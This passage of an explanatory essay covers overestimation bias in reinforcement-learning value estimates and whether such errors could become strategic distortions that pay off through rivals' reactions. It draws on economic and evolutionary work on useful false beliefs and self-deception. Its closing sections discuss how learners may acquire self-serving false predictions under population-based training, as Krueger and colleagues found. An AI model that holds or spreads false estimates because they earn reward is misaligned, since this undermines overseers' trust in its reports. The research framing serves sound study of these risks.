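Researchers often inflate an agent's value estimates on purpose. Under the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty, an agent adds a bonus to each action's estimated value, with larger bonuses for actions it knows less about. A common choice is c/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action. Suppose c is 2 and a cart has tried dock A 100 times and dock B four times, with average rewards of 4 and 3.5. The bonuses raise these to 4.2 and 4.5, so the cart goes to B. If B keeps averaging 3.5, its bonus shrinks, and after five more trips the cart returns to A.

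Overestimation need not fade with experience this way. After 100,000 updates to every bet in the roulette experiment, Q-learning still valued each at more than $22. A bonus that started at $35 and shrank in proportion to the square root of the number of updates would have fallen to 11 cents. Van Hasselt and colleagues called such errors "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty". They noted that these errors occur only after an update, whereas a bonus is largest for an action the agent has never tried.

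*Towards tractable optimism in model-based reinforcement learning* (Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues, 2021) requires a deliberately optimistic estimate to exceed the true value, but not by so much that it becomes inaccurate. Nothing keeps maximization bias within that range. It can still act as an accidental exploration bonus, because an agent that overrates an action tries it more often.

### A task in which overestimation helps

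Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) built a small task in *Maxmin Q-learning* to find out when an inflated estimate helps the agent. Every episode starts in state A, where the agent goes left or right. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left also gives a reward of 0, but leads to state B, which offers eight actions. Each ends the episode and gives a reward of μ plus a random number between −1 and 1. The agent should go left in the version of the task where μ is +0.1, and right in the version where μ is −0.1.

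The researchers compared Q-learning and double Q-learning with their own algorithm, Maxmin Q-learning. It keeps N tables, takes the lowest of the N estimates for each action, and uses the highest of these in the target:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \min_{i} Q_i(s',a')$$

With one table this is Q-learning, and each additional table lowers the target. Lan and colleagues extended Thrun and Schwartz's formula for equally good actions with uniform errors between −e and e. For eight actions, it gives these average errors before discounting:

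| Number of tables | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | +0.78e | +0.40e | +0.13e | −0.06e | −0.44e |

(The comparison holds e fixed. In practice the tables share the data, so e grows with the number of tables.)

All the agents picked a random action one time in ten, so they took the direction they rated lower in 5% of episodes. Lan and colleagues averaged the results over 5,000 runs. With μ at +0.1, Q-learning learned to go left fastest. Maxmin Q-learning with two to eight tables learned more slowly, and double Q-learning settled on a worse policy. With μ at −0.1, every algorithm learned to go right. Double Q-learning did so fastest, followed by the versions of Maxmin Q-learning with more tables.

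All the noise is in state B, so taking the maximum there inflates the estimate for going left but not the estimate for going right. An agent that overrates left keeps going there and can correct the error, but one that underrates left goes there in only one episode in 20, so its error can last much longer. The inflated estimate leads the agent to the reward when B is worth visiting, but makes it lose an average of 0.1 per visit when B isn't. In the first case, exploration may not be the whole benefit, since inflating the estimate for the better option also helps to rank it first.

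Q-learning computes its targets the same way in both versions, so its bias is a training artifact that happens to help in one of them. In general, Lan and colleagues expect overestimation to help where the noisiest regions are also the most valuable, and to hurt where those regions have low value.

In Lan and colleagues' other experiments, less overestimation mostly helped. In Mountain Car, an agent loses 1 point per step until it drives a car to a goal. They added noise to this penalty, and at the highest noise level Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps. Maxmin Q-learning was the most stable method as the noise increased. A neural-network version matched or beat the other algorithms in seven simple games, with the number of networks tuned for each game. In the three games where it finished clearly ahead, it learned more slowly at first. Lan and colleagues suggest it may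 have explored more early on. That would be the reverse of the small task, where overestimation encouraged exploration.

### What pessimism costs

*Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) described a corresponding problem with taking the lower of two critics' estimates and named it pessimistic underexploration. Suppose the cart has rarely driven at a speed of 2 and its critics disagree about the value of that speed. The lower estimate is then especially low, so the actor moves away from that speed. The cart therefore never collects the data that would settle the disagreement, even if 2 is the best speed.

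One type of agent uses an upper estimate of value to decide what to try and a lower one to compute its targets. *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents* (Nauman and Cygan, 2023) gives these two jobs to separate actors. An optimistic actor collects experience, while a pessimistic one supplies the actions for the targets. The algorithm adjusts the optimism automatically to keep the two actors a set distance apart. In both designs, optimism guides exploration without inflating the targets from which the agent learns.

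The case for pessimistic targets also depends on the critic's network. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, tested 64 versions of soft actor-critic (SAC) on 14 tasks, with ten runs each. Half the tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, where most involve making a simulated body move, and half from MetaWorld, where a robot arm handles objects. Each version combined up to three kinds of change:

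- **Changes to the value estimate**, such as clipping or Cetin and Celiktutan's adjustable penalty.
- **Changes to the network**, such as layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside each layer to a standard size.
- **Changes that keep the network able to learn**, such as resetting its weights from time to time.

The researchers measured overestimation by comparing the critic's estimates with returns from five runs of the current policy. Layer normalization reduced overestimation more than the methods designed to do so. Once an agent had normalization or resets, adding a correction to the value estimate tended to lower its performance. Clipping improved performance on locomotion tasks in the Control Suite but lowered it considerably on MetaWorld, where layer normalization also performed poorly.

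In all but two of the tasks, both with a simulated dog, agents with larger overestimates received less reward, so these results don't show that inflated estimates help an agent. On both benchmarks, overestimation was more strongly correlated with reward than any other measure was. Pessimism hurt performance because the network was already keeping the estimates down, so a further deduction could push them too low.

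The same group then built an agent, BRO, around this finding (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024, *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*). Its critic has about five million parameters, roughly seven times the usual size. BRO uses layer normalization and resets, and it computes targets from the average of its critics' estimates instead of clipping to the lowest. A separate optimistic actor explores. On 40 tasks from three benchmarks, BRO clearly outperformed the leading earlier agents. Restoring clipping was one of the three most damaging changes the researchers tried, along with shrinking the critic and updating it less often. The optimistic actor improved performance by about 10%, but optimistic exploration brought no improvement with a critic of 26 million parameters.

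On the dog tasks, BRO scored much lower with networks that did not keep its value estimates down. Its own network had an average estimate of 58 and a final score of 764 out of 1,000, while an ordinary network had an average estimate of 120,000 and a score of 167. Rewards in these tasks are at most 1 per step, so with the usual γ of 0.99 a discounted return can't exceed 100. A third network's average estimate was only 154, but its score was even lower, at 74, so overestimation was not the only problem.

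### Do newer agents still need clipping?

Several newer agents use clipping only on some tasks. *SimBa* (2024) presents a network design for large critics, and its version of SAC uses clipping only on HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid robot tasks. In *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) improved the design by holding the size of the network's weights and internal signals constant. Their agent uses clipping only on the two of its four benchmarks where an episode can end early in failure. Over 57 tasks, it had an average normalized score of 0.892, compared with 0.780 for the original design and 0.731 for a version of BRO with few updates per step. Their ablations did not isolate clipping, so its contribution to these scores is unknown.

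A plausible reason for the split is that one overrated action can make a robot fall and lose all its later rewards. The TD3 ablation fits this explanation, since HalfCheetah was the only one of its four robots that did better without clipping and the only one whose episodes don't end when it falls.

In August 2026, *V-Simba* extended the approach to agents that learn from camera images, and did not use clipping on any benchmark. Its design was more stable and scored higher than three other image-processing networks in a task where a simulated dog has to stand.

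Other recent agents still benefit from clipping. The agent in *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) combines clipping with distributional critics. On three locomotion tasks, removing either one clearly reduced performance, and removing both reduced it most. Döring and colleagues also tested their locally adjusted correction on simulated robots. It performed better than a single critic and an ordinary double estimator, but much worse than clipping.

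### Who selects a useful bias?

In Lan and colleagues' small task, an upward bias helped the agent by changing what it explored, and there was no other agent to influence. But this benefit was not the reason Q-learning kept the bias. Its update compares an estimate with a target, which does not measure how much reward the agent would have received with a lower estimate.

The selection usually happens outside the update, when researchers compare returns and keep the best setting. Lan and colleagues chose the number of networks for each game this way, and Özalp chose the size of the penalty the same way. Each of these settings raises or lowers many estimates at once, so the researchers were not selecting individual false estimates.

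Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, automated this choice. Their method, TOP, adds a bandit to an actor-critic agent. A bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among a few options and learns from the payoffs. Here it has two options, β = 0 and β = −1, and the agent learns as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, the bandit picks β at random, according to its current probabilities. At first both options are equally likely.
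2. During the episode, the agent trains its actor and both critics with the value estimate Q̄ + βσ. Here Q̄ is the average of the two critics' estimates, and σ is their difference divided by √2. If the critics estimate 5 and 4, β = 0 gives 4.5 and β = −1 gives about 3.8, slightly less than the 4 that clipping would give.
3. At the end of the episode, the bandit compares the total reward R_m with the previous episode's total and updates the weight w of the option it used:

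$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\frac{R_m - R_{m-1}}{p}$$

Here η is a step size and p is the bandit's probability of choosing that option. Dividing by p compensates for unlikely options getting fewer updates. In the next episode, the bandit is more likely to choose options with higher weights.

If each option has a probability of 0.5, the bandit picks β = 0, and total reward rises from 3,000 to 3,100, the weight of β = 0 rises by 200η. The update does not use the accuracy of the estimates.

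Moskovitz and colleagues added TOP to TD3 and ran it ten times per task for a million steps. Their version also has distributional critics, so they tested each addition separately:

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,566 | 3,390 | 4,242 | 5,386 |
| With the bandit only | 12,477 | 3,458 | 6,096 | 5,445 |
| With distributional critics only | 11,170 | 3,392 | 5,642 | 5,003 |
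| With both | 13,144 | 3,688 | 6,336 | 5,899 |

Among agents trained with a fixed β, the optimistic one did better on HalfCheetah and the pessimistic one on Hopper. TOP matched the better of the two on each. During training on Ant, TOP's bandit shifted toward pessimism until about halfway through, then toward optimism. On Humanoid, it shifted toward optimism over time. If optimism helped only by encouraging early exploration, we would expect it to decrease over time instead. Perhaps pessimism matters less once the critics have become more accurate.

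The benefit of β = 0 may not come from inflated estimates. Moskovitz and colleagues call this setting optimistic because they expect the critics' average to be too high. But the experiments compared returns, which don't show whether the estimates were too high. On HalfCheetah, the average may have helped by avoiding an underestimate.

The method has practical limits too. The researchers have to specify the options in advance. The bandit also gets only one signal per episode.

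Cetin and Celiktutan's method adjusts the penalty to make the estimates accurate, while TOP adjusts it to increase the return. In the comparison of 64 agents, TOP was the only correction to the value estimate that stood out as effective, particularly on the Control Suite. Cetin and Celiktutan's was the least reliable. This suggests that the most accurate estimates do not always produce the highest return, but the evidence is weak because the two methods differ in other ways and Cetin and Celiktutan's can miss an error that all estimates share.

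If β = 0 does inflate the estimates, a bandit that learns to choose it more often has selected a bias because it increases reward. On HalfCheetah, the bias would still not be a strategic distortion, because the robot is alone and can gain only through its own behaviour. In a task with other agents, the bandit would favour the bias just as much if the gain came from their reactions, because its only feedback is the total reward.

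## When would a false belief be selected because it pays?

Natural selection, like TOP's bandit, responds to payoffs rather than accuracy. In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett (2009) asked whether it has ever favoured false beliefs in people because they were useful. They were looking for exceptions to the usual presumption that true beliefs help an organism survive and false ones get it into trouble. Their conditions exclude most of the candidates.

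### Breakdown, limits and design

McKay and Dennett call any belief that is at least partly false a misbelief. Some misbeliefs come from a breakdown in the system that forms beliefs, as in a rare delusion where a person takes his own reflection for a stranger. Others arise while the system works normally, within its limits. A straight stick looks bent in water because our visual system doesn't correct for refraction, and a sensible person may believe a skilful liar. The inflated value in a Q-learning target is more like the second kind, since the update runs exactly as its designer wrote it.

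An adaptive misbelief also comes from a system that is working properly, but here the system tends to produce it because such misbeliefs benefited the people who held them.

Natural selection can favor a false belief only if the benefit is systematic. McKay and Dennett borrow the example of Harry, who correctly remembers when his flight leaves, catches it, and dies when it crashes. A false belief about the departure time would have saved him, but a single lucky benefit isn't enough for selection to favor such beliefs.

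The false belief itself must also be useful, not just a by-product of a useful system. An oversensitive smoke detector is better than one that misses fires, but its false alarms benefit nobody, and a detector that caught every fire without them would be better still. Likewise, people who overrate their chances may try more often and so succeed more often, without gaining anything from the attempts that fail.

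Finally, the false belief must explain the behaviour better than a cautious rule of action does. Someone who looks both ways on an empty road need only believe that a car might be coming. An animal can avoid doubtful food without believing that it is poisonous. Many supposed examples of useful error don't meet this condition, because they only show that people act as if something were true when wrongly treating it as false would do more harm.

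Useful falsehoods also tend to wear off. An alarm clock that runs ten minutes fast stops getting its owner up early once the owner finds out. People who put on distorting lenses make mistakes at first, but within days their brains adjust to the false signals and they move about normally. A false signal can keep its effect only if its receiver can't learn to discount it.

After applying these tests, McKay and Dennett kept one group of candidates, which psychologists call positive illusions: unrealistically favourable views of oneself, one's family or one's future. Some of their evidence comes from a study of gay men diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier, in the late 1980s. Men who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months earlier than those who scored low. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, time since diagnosis, symptoms and the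 men's own reports of their health. Even so, some men may have accepted death because they sensed a decline that these measures missed. If the illusion prolonged lives, it worked through the patient's own body or behaviour. It would then be an adaptive misbelief but not a strategic distortion, which has to work through other agents.

### Common because useful?

Commentators disagreed about whether these conditions were too loose or too strict. Cokely and Feltz, in *Adaptive diversity and misbelief*, argued that they are easy to meet, since most beliefs depart from reality in some way and many bring some benefit. They also doubted the evidence that people overrate themselves. A small number of drivers cause most accidents, so most drivers are in fact better than average. If nine drivers have no accidents and a tenth has ten, the average is one accident per driver, and nine of the ten drivers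 have fewer than that.

McKay and Dennett replied in *Our Evolving Beliefs About Evolved Misbelief*. They accepted the point about drivers but noted that people also overrate themselves on normally distributed traits, where it doesn't apply. They also restated their conditions more fully. The false belief must benefit the person who holds it, which excludes lies that benefit the liar rather than the victim who believes them, and it must increase the holder's reproduction, not just their comfort.

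The objection that matters most for value overestimation comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who argued that an error can be common and useful without being common *because* it is useful. The psychologist David Dunning gave an example of another way an error could persist. People who underestimate others' trustworthiness seldom find out, because they don't give others the chance to prove them wrong. Lan and colleagues' agent had the same problem when it underrated the left turn and so rarely took it.

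McKay and Dennett agreed that a false belief's usefulness alone doesn't establish its cause. But they replied that researchers can test such hypotheses in principle, although some tests would take thousands of years of observation. They added that an error may begin as a by-product and later persist because it is useful. That seems right, but it makes an error's history harder to reconstruct from its present effects.

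Two other commentators, Martie Haselton and David Buss, objected to the condition about rules of action. They argued that evolution may have produced a false belief even where a cautious or bold rule could have worked. McKay and Dennett conceded that this is an empirical question. Of Haselton and Buss's suggestions, the one they found most promising was that a man's inflated confidence might itself attract women. In that case, the belief would benefit him because of how someone else responds to it.

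### Two firms and one false belief

An example from economics shows how such a response can make a false belief profitable. Two firms sell the same product and have no costs. The price is 12 minus their total output, and each firm chooses its output to maximize its own profit. If both know this, each makes 4 units. The price is then 12 − 8 = 4, and each firm earns 16. Neither can earn more by changing only its own output, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

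Now suppose firm 1 falsely believes that the price is 15 minus total output, and firm 2 knows that firm 1 believes this. If x₁ and x₂ are the two outputs, each firm's best choice given the other's is

$$x_1 = \frac{15 - x_2}{2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{12 - x_1}{2}$$

In the solution, firm 1 produces 6 units and firm 2 produces 3. The true price is 3, so firm 1 earns 18 and firm 2 earns 9. Firm 1 gains 2 from its mistake because firm 2 expected it to produce a lot and therefore reduced its own output.

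If firm 2 does not notice the false belief, it still produces 4. Firm 1 expects this and produces (15 − 4)/2 = 5.5. The price falls to 2.5 and firm 1 earns 13.75, which is 2.25 less than with a true belief. Whether the false belief helps or hurts firm 1 therefore depends on whether firm 2 reacts to it.

Firm 2 can respond to firm 1's output without knowing what firm 1 believes. If it sees firm 1 make 5.5, it cuts its own output to 3.25. Firm 1 then raises its output to 5.875, firm 2 cuts to about 3.06, and their outputs soon approach 6 and 3.

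The belief must also bind its holder. Once firm 2 has cut back to 3 units, a firm 1 that knew the truth would make 4.5 units instead of 6 and earn 20.25 instead of 18. If firm 2 foresaw this, it would not cut back so far. Firm 1's false belief keeps it at 6 units because that looks like its best choice. Merely announcing 6 units would be a bluff, which firm 2 would have little reason to believe. A binding contract to make 6 units would earn the same 18 without any false belief. The gain comes from the commitment, so a false belief has an advantage only where the agent lacks an easier way to commit itself.

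### When both firms can be wrong

Firm 2 can gain from the same mistake. The table shows firm 1's profit, then firm 2's, when each firm knows what the other believes.

| | Firm 2 believes 12 | Firm 2 believes 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 believes 12 | 16 and 16 | 9 and 18 |
| Firm 1 believes 15 | 18 and 9 | 10 and 10 |

Each firm earns more with the false belief, whatever the other firm believes. But if both hold it, each earns 10, compared with 16 if neither does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides end up worse off when each makes its own best choice.

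Kyle and Wang (1997), in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, found the same pattern in a model of two informed traders in a financial market. An overconfident trader can earn more than a rational opponent, and more than he would if he were rational. As in the example of the two firms, his overconfidence acts as a commitment. For some parameter values, two competing funds both hire overconfident managers and end up in a prisoner's dilemma. The funds can choose such managers without being overconfident themselves, much as a bandit can choose an optimistic setting without any of its own estimates being too high.

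Heifetz and Spiegel (2001), in *The Evolution of Biased Perceptions*, asked how large a bias would become if selection could adjust it. In their main example, individuals from a large population meet in random pairs. Each chooses an action x, such as an output or a level of effort, and gets a true payoff of

$$(\alpha - b\,x_{\text{other}} - x)\,x$$

Each individual believes that α is larger or smaller than it is by some bias τ, and can recognize the other's bias. Individuals with higher true payoffs become more common, whether through reproduction, upbringing or imitation. For b between −1 and 1, everyone ends up with the same bias:

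$$\hat\tau = \frac{b^2}{4 + 2b - b^2}\,\alpha$$

The two firms are the limiting case with b = 1 and α = 12, which gives a bias of 12/5 = 2.4. Each firm then makes 4.8 units and earns 11.52, less than the 16 each would earn if both had true beliefs. But a newcomer with true beliefs would earn 10.24 against a biased rival, so the bias persists.

When b is negative, each individual's effort helps the other, and shared optimism can make both better off. With α = 12 and b = −0.5, for example, each gets about 66.6 instead of 64. When b is zero, neither affects the other and the bias disappears.

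### Why a small bias usually pays

These results come from particular formulas, but bias can be beneficial much more generally. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proves that in almost every game of a broad class, and for almost every way of distorting a player's view of the payoffs, some amount of distortion benefits the player.

A small bias affects a player's profit much less through the player's own action than through the rival's. Suppose firm 1 overestimates the 12 by only 0.3. If firm 2 doesn't react, firm 1 loses 0.0225, because its output is still close to the best one and profit is nearly flat there. If firm 2 knows about the bias and reacts, firm 1 gains 0.38. Raising the bias tenfold, to 3, multiplies the loss without a reaction by 100 but the gain with one by only about five. This is why moderate biases do better than extreme ones in these models.

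The theorem assumes that players choose from a continuous range of actions and can see each other's distortions, or at least reach the equilibrium they would reach if they could. It also assumes that this equilibrium is not at the edge of the range. In a game with only a few possible moves, a slight bias may not change anyone's move, so the argument fails.

The theorem also doesn't say that the useful distortion is an overestimate. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, worked out the direction under stronger assumptions, including a single equilibrium for every pair of biases. Optimism about one's own actions evolves in two situations:

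- More action by one player hurts the other, and each does less when the other does more. The two firms are an example.
- More action by one player helps the other, and each does more when the other does more. Two partners whose efforts reinforce each other are an example.

In the mixed cases, pessimism evolves instead of optimism. Suppose two neighbours maintain a shared drain, and each does less work when the other does more. If one underestimates what his work achieves, he will do less, and the other will make up part of the difference. An agent that benefits from false beliefs about the value of its actions should therefore underestimate that value in some games, whereas maximization bias pushes the highest estimate up in every game.

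### When nobody sees the belief

Heifetz and Spiegel also let the players recognize each other's biases only some of the time. If they fail to do so in a share p of their meetings, the long-run bias for the two firms is

$$\frac{24(1-p)}{10-p}$$

The bias is 2.4 when players always recognize each other, 1.26 when they do so half the time, 0.26 when they do so one time in ten, and zero when they never do. Acting alone has the same effect as not being recognized, because a player who affects nobody can only lose by being wrong. Firms that spent half their time in markets without a rival would also end up with a bias of 1.26.

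Imprecise observation is less of an obstacle. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz and colleagues gave each player a signal of the other's bias with bounded noise, and biases still survived in their example. In a working version of the paper, the biases converged to the same size as with perfect observation, provided that the initial biases lay within a bounded but large enough range.

The number of competitors also matters. Heifetz and Spiegel contrast their result with a model by the economist Alvaro Sandroni, in which a market drives out traders who make inaccurate predictions. Traders in a large competitive market are anonymous and too small to affect anyone else, so a false belief can't win them concessions.

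### Why experience doesn't correct the belief

Firm 1 expects a price of 15 − 9 = 6 and a profit of 36, but it gets a price of 3 and a profit of 18, so a single sale should reveal the mistake. The cart whose inflated estimate kept its rival out of the loading bay had the same problem.

Heifetz and Spiegel suggest that an optimist's belief survives because he ignores some bad news. Suppose the true figure of 12 is the average of good years at 18 and equally common bad years at 6. A firm that dismisses two out of three bad years as flukes will count three good years for every bad one. Its estimate will settle at (3 × 18 + 6)/4 = 15, and more experience will make the firm more certain of that estimate.

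If the resulting optimism is advantageous, selection will favour both the optimism and this faulty way of learning. Heifetz and Spiegel offer this as an evolutionary explanation of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and remember evidence that supports what one already thinks. But they assume that some people learn this way from the start, so their model explains why the habit might spread but not how it arose.

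### Contests without an audience

A model by the political scientists Dominic Johnson and James Fowler seems not to depend on observation. In *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2011), two individuals can each claim a resource worth r. Each judges the other's strength imperfectly and claims the resource if it thinks it is stronger. If only one claims the resource, it gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c from fighting, and the stronger one wins the resource. If neither does, neither gets it. Johnson and Fowler found that overconfidence evolves when r is large enough compared with c.

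A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the rival claims the resource half the time, and either side is equally likely to win a fight. Claiming it then brings an average of

$$\tfrac12 r + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 r - c\right) = \tfrac34 r - \tfrac12 c$$

With r = 4 and c = 2, claiming a resource brings 2, while standing back brings nothing. An individual that slightly overestimates its strength will claim resources that a more accurate one would leave.

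The rival doesn't have to know about the overconfidence, because part of the gain comes from resources that nobody else claims. This also makes the false belief unnecessary, since an individual that judges its strength accurately could do just as well by following the rule "claim it unless you are clearly weaker". By McKay and Dennett's standard, the model explains bold behaviour better than false belief. It therefore doesn't contradict the example of the two firms, in which the gain came from changing the rival's behaviour.

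### Deceiving oneself to persuade others

The biologist Robert Trivers argued in his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* that selection should favour some self-deception, because people who know they are lying may give themselves away. The drawback is that people who believe their own lies can't use the truth. For example, someone who believes his own lie about where the food is won't find it either.

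When McKay and Dennett reviewed the theory in 2009, they knew of no direct evidence for it, and a preliminary experiment by McKay and two colleagues gave some evidence against it. Groups of strangers talked briefly and then played an anonymous game in which each could cooperate with or exploit each of the others. Each player could then double the stakes with one partner, and players were less likely to choose people who scored high on a questionnaire measure of self-deception. The experiment tested whether self-deceivers seem trustworthy in general, not whether a particular false belief helps someone argue a particular case.

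In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested whether people become more overconfident when they can profit from persuading others. Participants took a demanding cognitive test, and the researchers then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before these conversations, everyone privately estimated their own performance. Those who knew they could earn money were more overconfident than the rest. Because the estimates were private, they were probably not bluffing.

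The researchers also gave participants noisy feedback on their performance, which made some more confident than others by luck. The prospect of persuading others raised people's confidence, and higher confidence made them more persuasive, so the experiment supports both parts of Trivers's idea. The evidence for the link between the two parts is less direct, because the confidence that made people persuasive came from the feedback and not from self-deception.

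## What evidence separates a training artifact from a strategic distortion?

A strategic distortion needs a training process that favours a false estimate because of what it earns. Standard value learning contains no such process.

### What does training reward?

DQN and most critics learn by reducing a squared error:

$$\big(y - Q(s,a)\big)^2$$

The algorithm treats the target, y, as a fixed number during the update, so it can reduce the error only by moving the estimate towards y. Reward affects the estimate only through y. If a false estimate leads to more reward, y rises and the estimate follows, but the error is still smallest when the estimate equals y.

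*Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) shows that mean absolute error is a better objective than mean squared error for keeping the learned policy close to the best one. But mean absolute error still penalises a prediction for missing its target.

In the example with two carts, the first cart estimates the bay's value at 6, and the shelf returns 2. Suppose each trip moves the estimate halfway towards the return. When both carts drive to the bay, they block each other and get 1, so the first cart's estimate falls to 3.5, then 2.25, then about 1.6. After three blocked trips, it prefers the shelf. If the second cart gives way after one trip, the first cart's estimate settles near 3.6, which is correct and still higher than the shelf's 2. The false estimate may have won the first cart the bay, but the cart keeps the bay after training corrects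 the estimate.

Fujimoto and colleagues derive an identity that shows how strongly training pulls against an overestimate. Let δ be the target minus the estimate at each step. Then

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = E\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,(r_i - \delta_i)\Big]$$

The estimate equals the expected return minus the expected discounted sum of future temporal-difference errors (δ). The estimate can exceed the expected return only if some targets are lower than the estimates they correct, and the update lowers the estimate at those steps.

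In roulette, for example, Q-learning's highest estimate after 100,000 trials was $22.67, while its average target was −0.05 + 0.95 × 22.67, or about $21.48. Over an endless game with γ = 0.95, that gap of $1.19 per step adds up to 1.19/0.05, or about $23.70, which is the whole overestimate. Because the target was below the estimate, training was pulling the estimate down, but very slowly, with a step size of 1/100,000. In a strategic distortion, something would have to push the estimate back up.

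In an actor-critic agent, the actor is trained to choose actions that the critic rates highly, but its updates change only its own weights. The critic's weights change only to fit the targets. Fujimoto and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the critic overestimates the value of a poor action and the actor then chooses it more often. This happens whether or not the action earns more reward, so training isn't selecting estimates for the benefit of being wrong, even though the loop can look like selection for error.

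### Six tests

This argument depends on how the algorithm works. The following tests rely on behaviour instead, so they also apply to agents with more complicated training.

| Test | If the error is a training artifact | If it is a strategic distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Does the error vary with noise and the number of actions? | Yes, as the statistics predict | Only if these change how others react |
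| Does it appear with no other agent present? | Yes | Not in an agent that has always been alone |
| Does repairing the estimator remove it? | Yes | Perhaps at first, but selection should restore it |
| Does the agent lose by the repair? | Sometimes, for reasons that don't involve others | Yes, because others change their behaviour |
| Must others be able to see or infer the estimate? | No | Yes |
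| Would a changed policy with accurate estimates do as well? | Yes | Only if the agent can commit itself in another way |

Overestimation varies with noise and the number of actions, and it grew with the number of actions in the task where every action was worth 0. This is strong evidence that taking the maximum causes an error, but it doesn't exclude a second cause. A strategic component would be whatever remained after accounting for the noise, and it should change with the other agents' reactions.

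The strongest evidence is that overestimation appeared in roulette and in simulated robots, where the agents had nobody to influence. These agents learned their estimates from scratch in those tasks, so the overestimation was not left over from earlier training among rivals. An agent that had trained among rivals might keep a distortion when it is later alone, because a trait can persist where it no longer helps. McKay and Dennett give the example of an immune system that attacks a transplanted heart because it evolved to attack foreign matter, and transplants played no part in that evolution.

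Repairing the estimator also provides strong evidence of a training artifact, because when researchers changed how the agent computes its targets, the error changed as predicted. Nagarajan and colleagues, for example, reduced overestimation by training two value functions and making them more independent. A repair could also temporarily remove a strategic distortion, so the test is most informative if training continues long enough for selection to restore the distortion.

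The least informative test is whether correcting the overestimation hurts performance, and the results are mixed. Most Atari scores improved with less overestimation, but TD3 did slightly better on HalfCheetah without the clipping it uses to reduce overestimation. A drop in performance could mean that the correction made the estimates too low or reduced exploration. It would support a strategic explanation only if it disappeared when the other agents couldn't react.

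Overestimation occurs even when an agent is alone, so it doesn't depend on anyone seeing the estimates. This follows from the second test and adds little new evidence. A separate test of visibility would train agents together twice, giving the others access to the first agent's estimates in only one run. The others might still infer the estimates from the first agent's actions, so the experiment would have to limit that too.

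If an agent can get the same benefit from accurate estimates and a changed policy, it doesn't need the overestimate. The evidence for this is good where the benefit comes from exploration, because a separate optimistic actor can explore without inflating the targets. For other benefits, researchers could freeze a trained actor, refit its critic to complete returns and let the agent keep playing. Its behaviour would stay the same because the actor can run without the critic. If its reward also stayed the same, the agent no longer needed the false estimate. The estimate might still have been necessary earlier, to train the actor. To check, researchers would have to repeat the training with an accurate critic and encourage the same bold behaviour directly, for example with a bonus.

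### What if the actor and critic share a network?

Some agents use one network with two outputs, one for the action and one for the value estimate. Training then reduces a combined loss:

$$L = L_{\text{actor}} + c\,L_{\text{critic}}$$

The coefficient c sets the weight of the critic's loss. The policy's loss and the critic's loss both change the shared layers, so an update that makes a rewarding action more likely can also change the value estimates, in which case the critic's errors are not independent of reward.

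The actor's loss has a limited effect on the value estimates because the final layer that produces them still learns only from prediction error. If that layer adds a constant to every estimate, training adjusts the constant until the average error is zero. The actor's loss could therefore leave some estimates too high and others too low, but it couldn't keep them all too high relative to their targets once training has settled.

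The actor's loss also credits actions rather than estimates. Suppose a change in the shared layers makes a cart accelerate towards the bay and also happens to raise its estimate of the bay's value. The rival turns away, and training keeps the change because the acceleration earns reward. The false estimate is a by-product, so it fails McKay and Dennett's condition that the false belief itself must be useful. It would meet that condition only if the estimate affected the rival and the update could credit the estimate for that effect.

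Nagarajan and colleagues found that shared layers raise overestimation, but in their work two value functions shared the layers, rather than an actor and a critic, so the finding doesn't settle the question.

Researchers could test a shared actor-critic network by stopping the actor's loss from changing the shared layers and comparing the value errors with those of the ordinary version. They would need to make this comparison both with rivals that adapt and with rivals whose policies are fixed. If the error persists because rivals react to it in ways that earn the agent more reward, it should be larger only when the actor's loss reaches the shared layers and the rivals adapt. Separate actor and critic networks would be a useful further control.

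### When an outer loop selects on returns

Many projects train a large number of agents and keep those that earn the most reward. This selection is a more serious exception, because it can favour an error that the ordinary learning update would remove.

The simplest version is a search over hyperparameters, the settings that researchers otherwise choose by hand. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes one over a deep Q-learning agent's learning rate, exploration schedule and batch size. None of these is a value estimate, but the roulette experiment showed that the learning rate affects how long early errors last. A search that compares settings only by their returns may therefore select one that makes value estimates less accurate.

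Population-based training runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. The copies include the network's weights as well as its settings, so a learner's false predictions can spread if that learner performs well.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed that a learner can acquire a false prediction because it reduces later error. In one test, the learner had to predict two random numbers that both averaged 0, so the best prediction for each was 0. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other had no randomness at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 therefore added about 0.25 to the current expected squared error but removed the other number's variance from the error at the next step. Learners given ordinary training made the correct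 prediction, but large populations given population-based training often learned the false one, especially when copying was frequent.

Context swapping, a control that moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, largely removed the effect. The next learner gets the benefit of a false prediction, so the learner that made it gains no advantage over the others.

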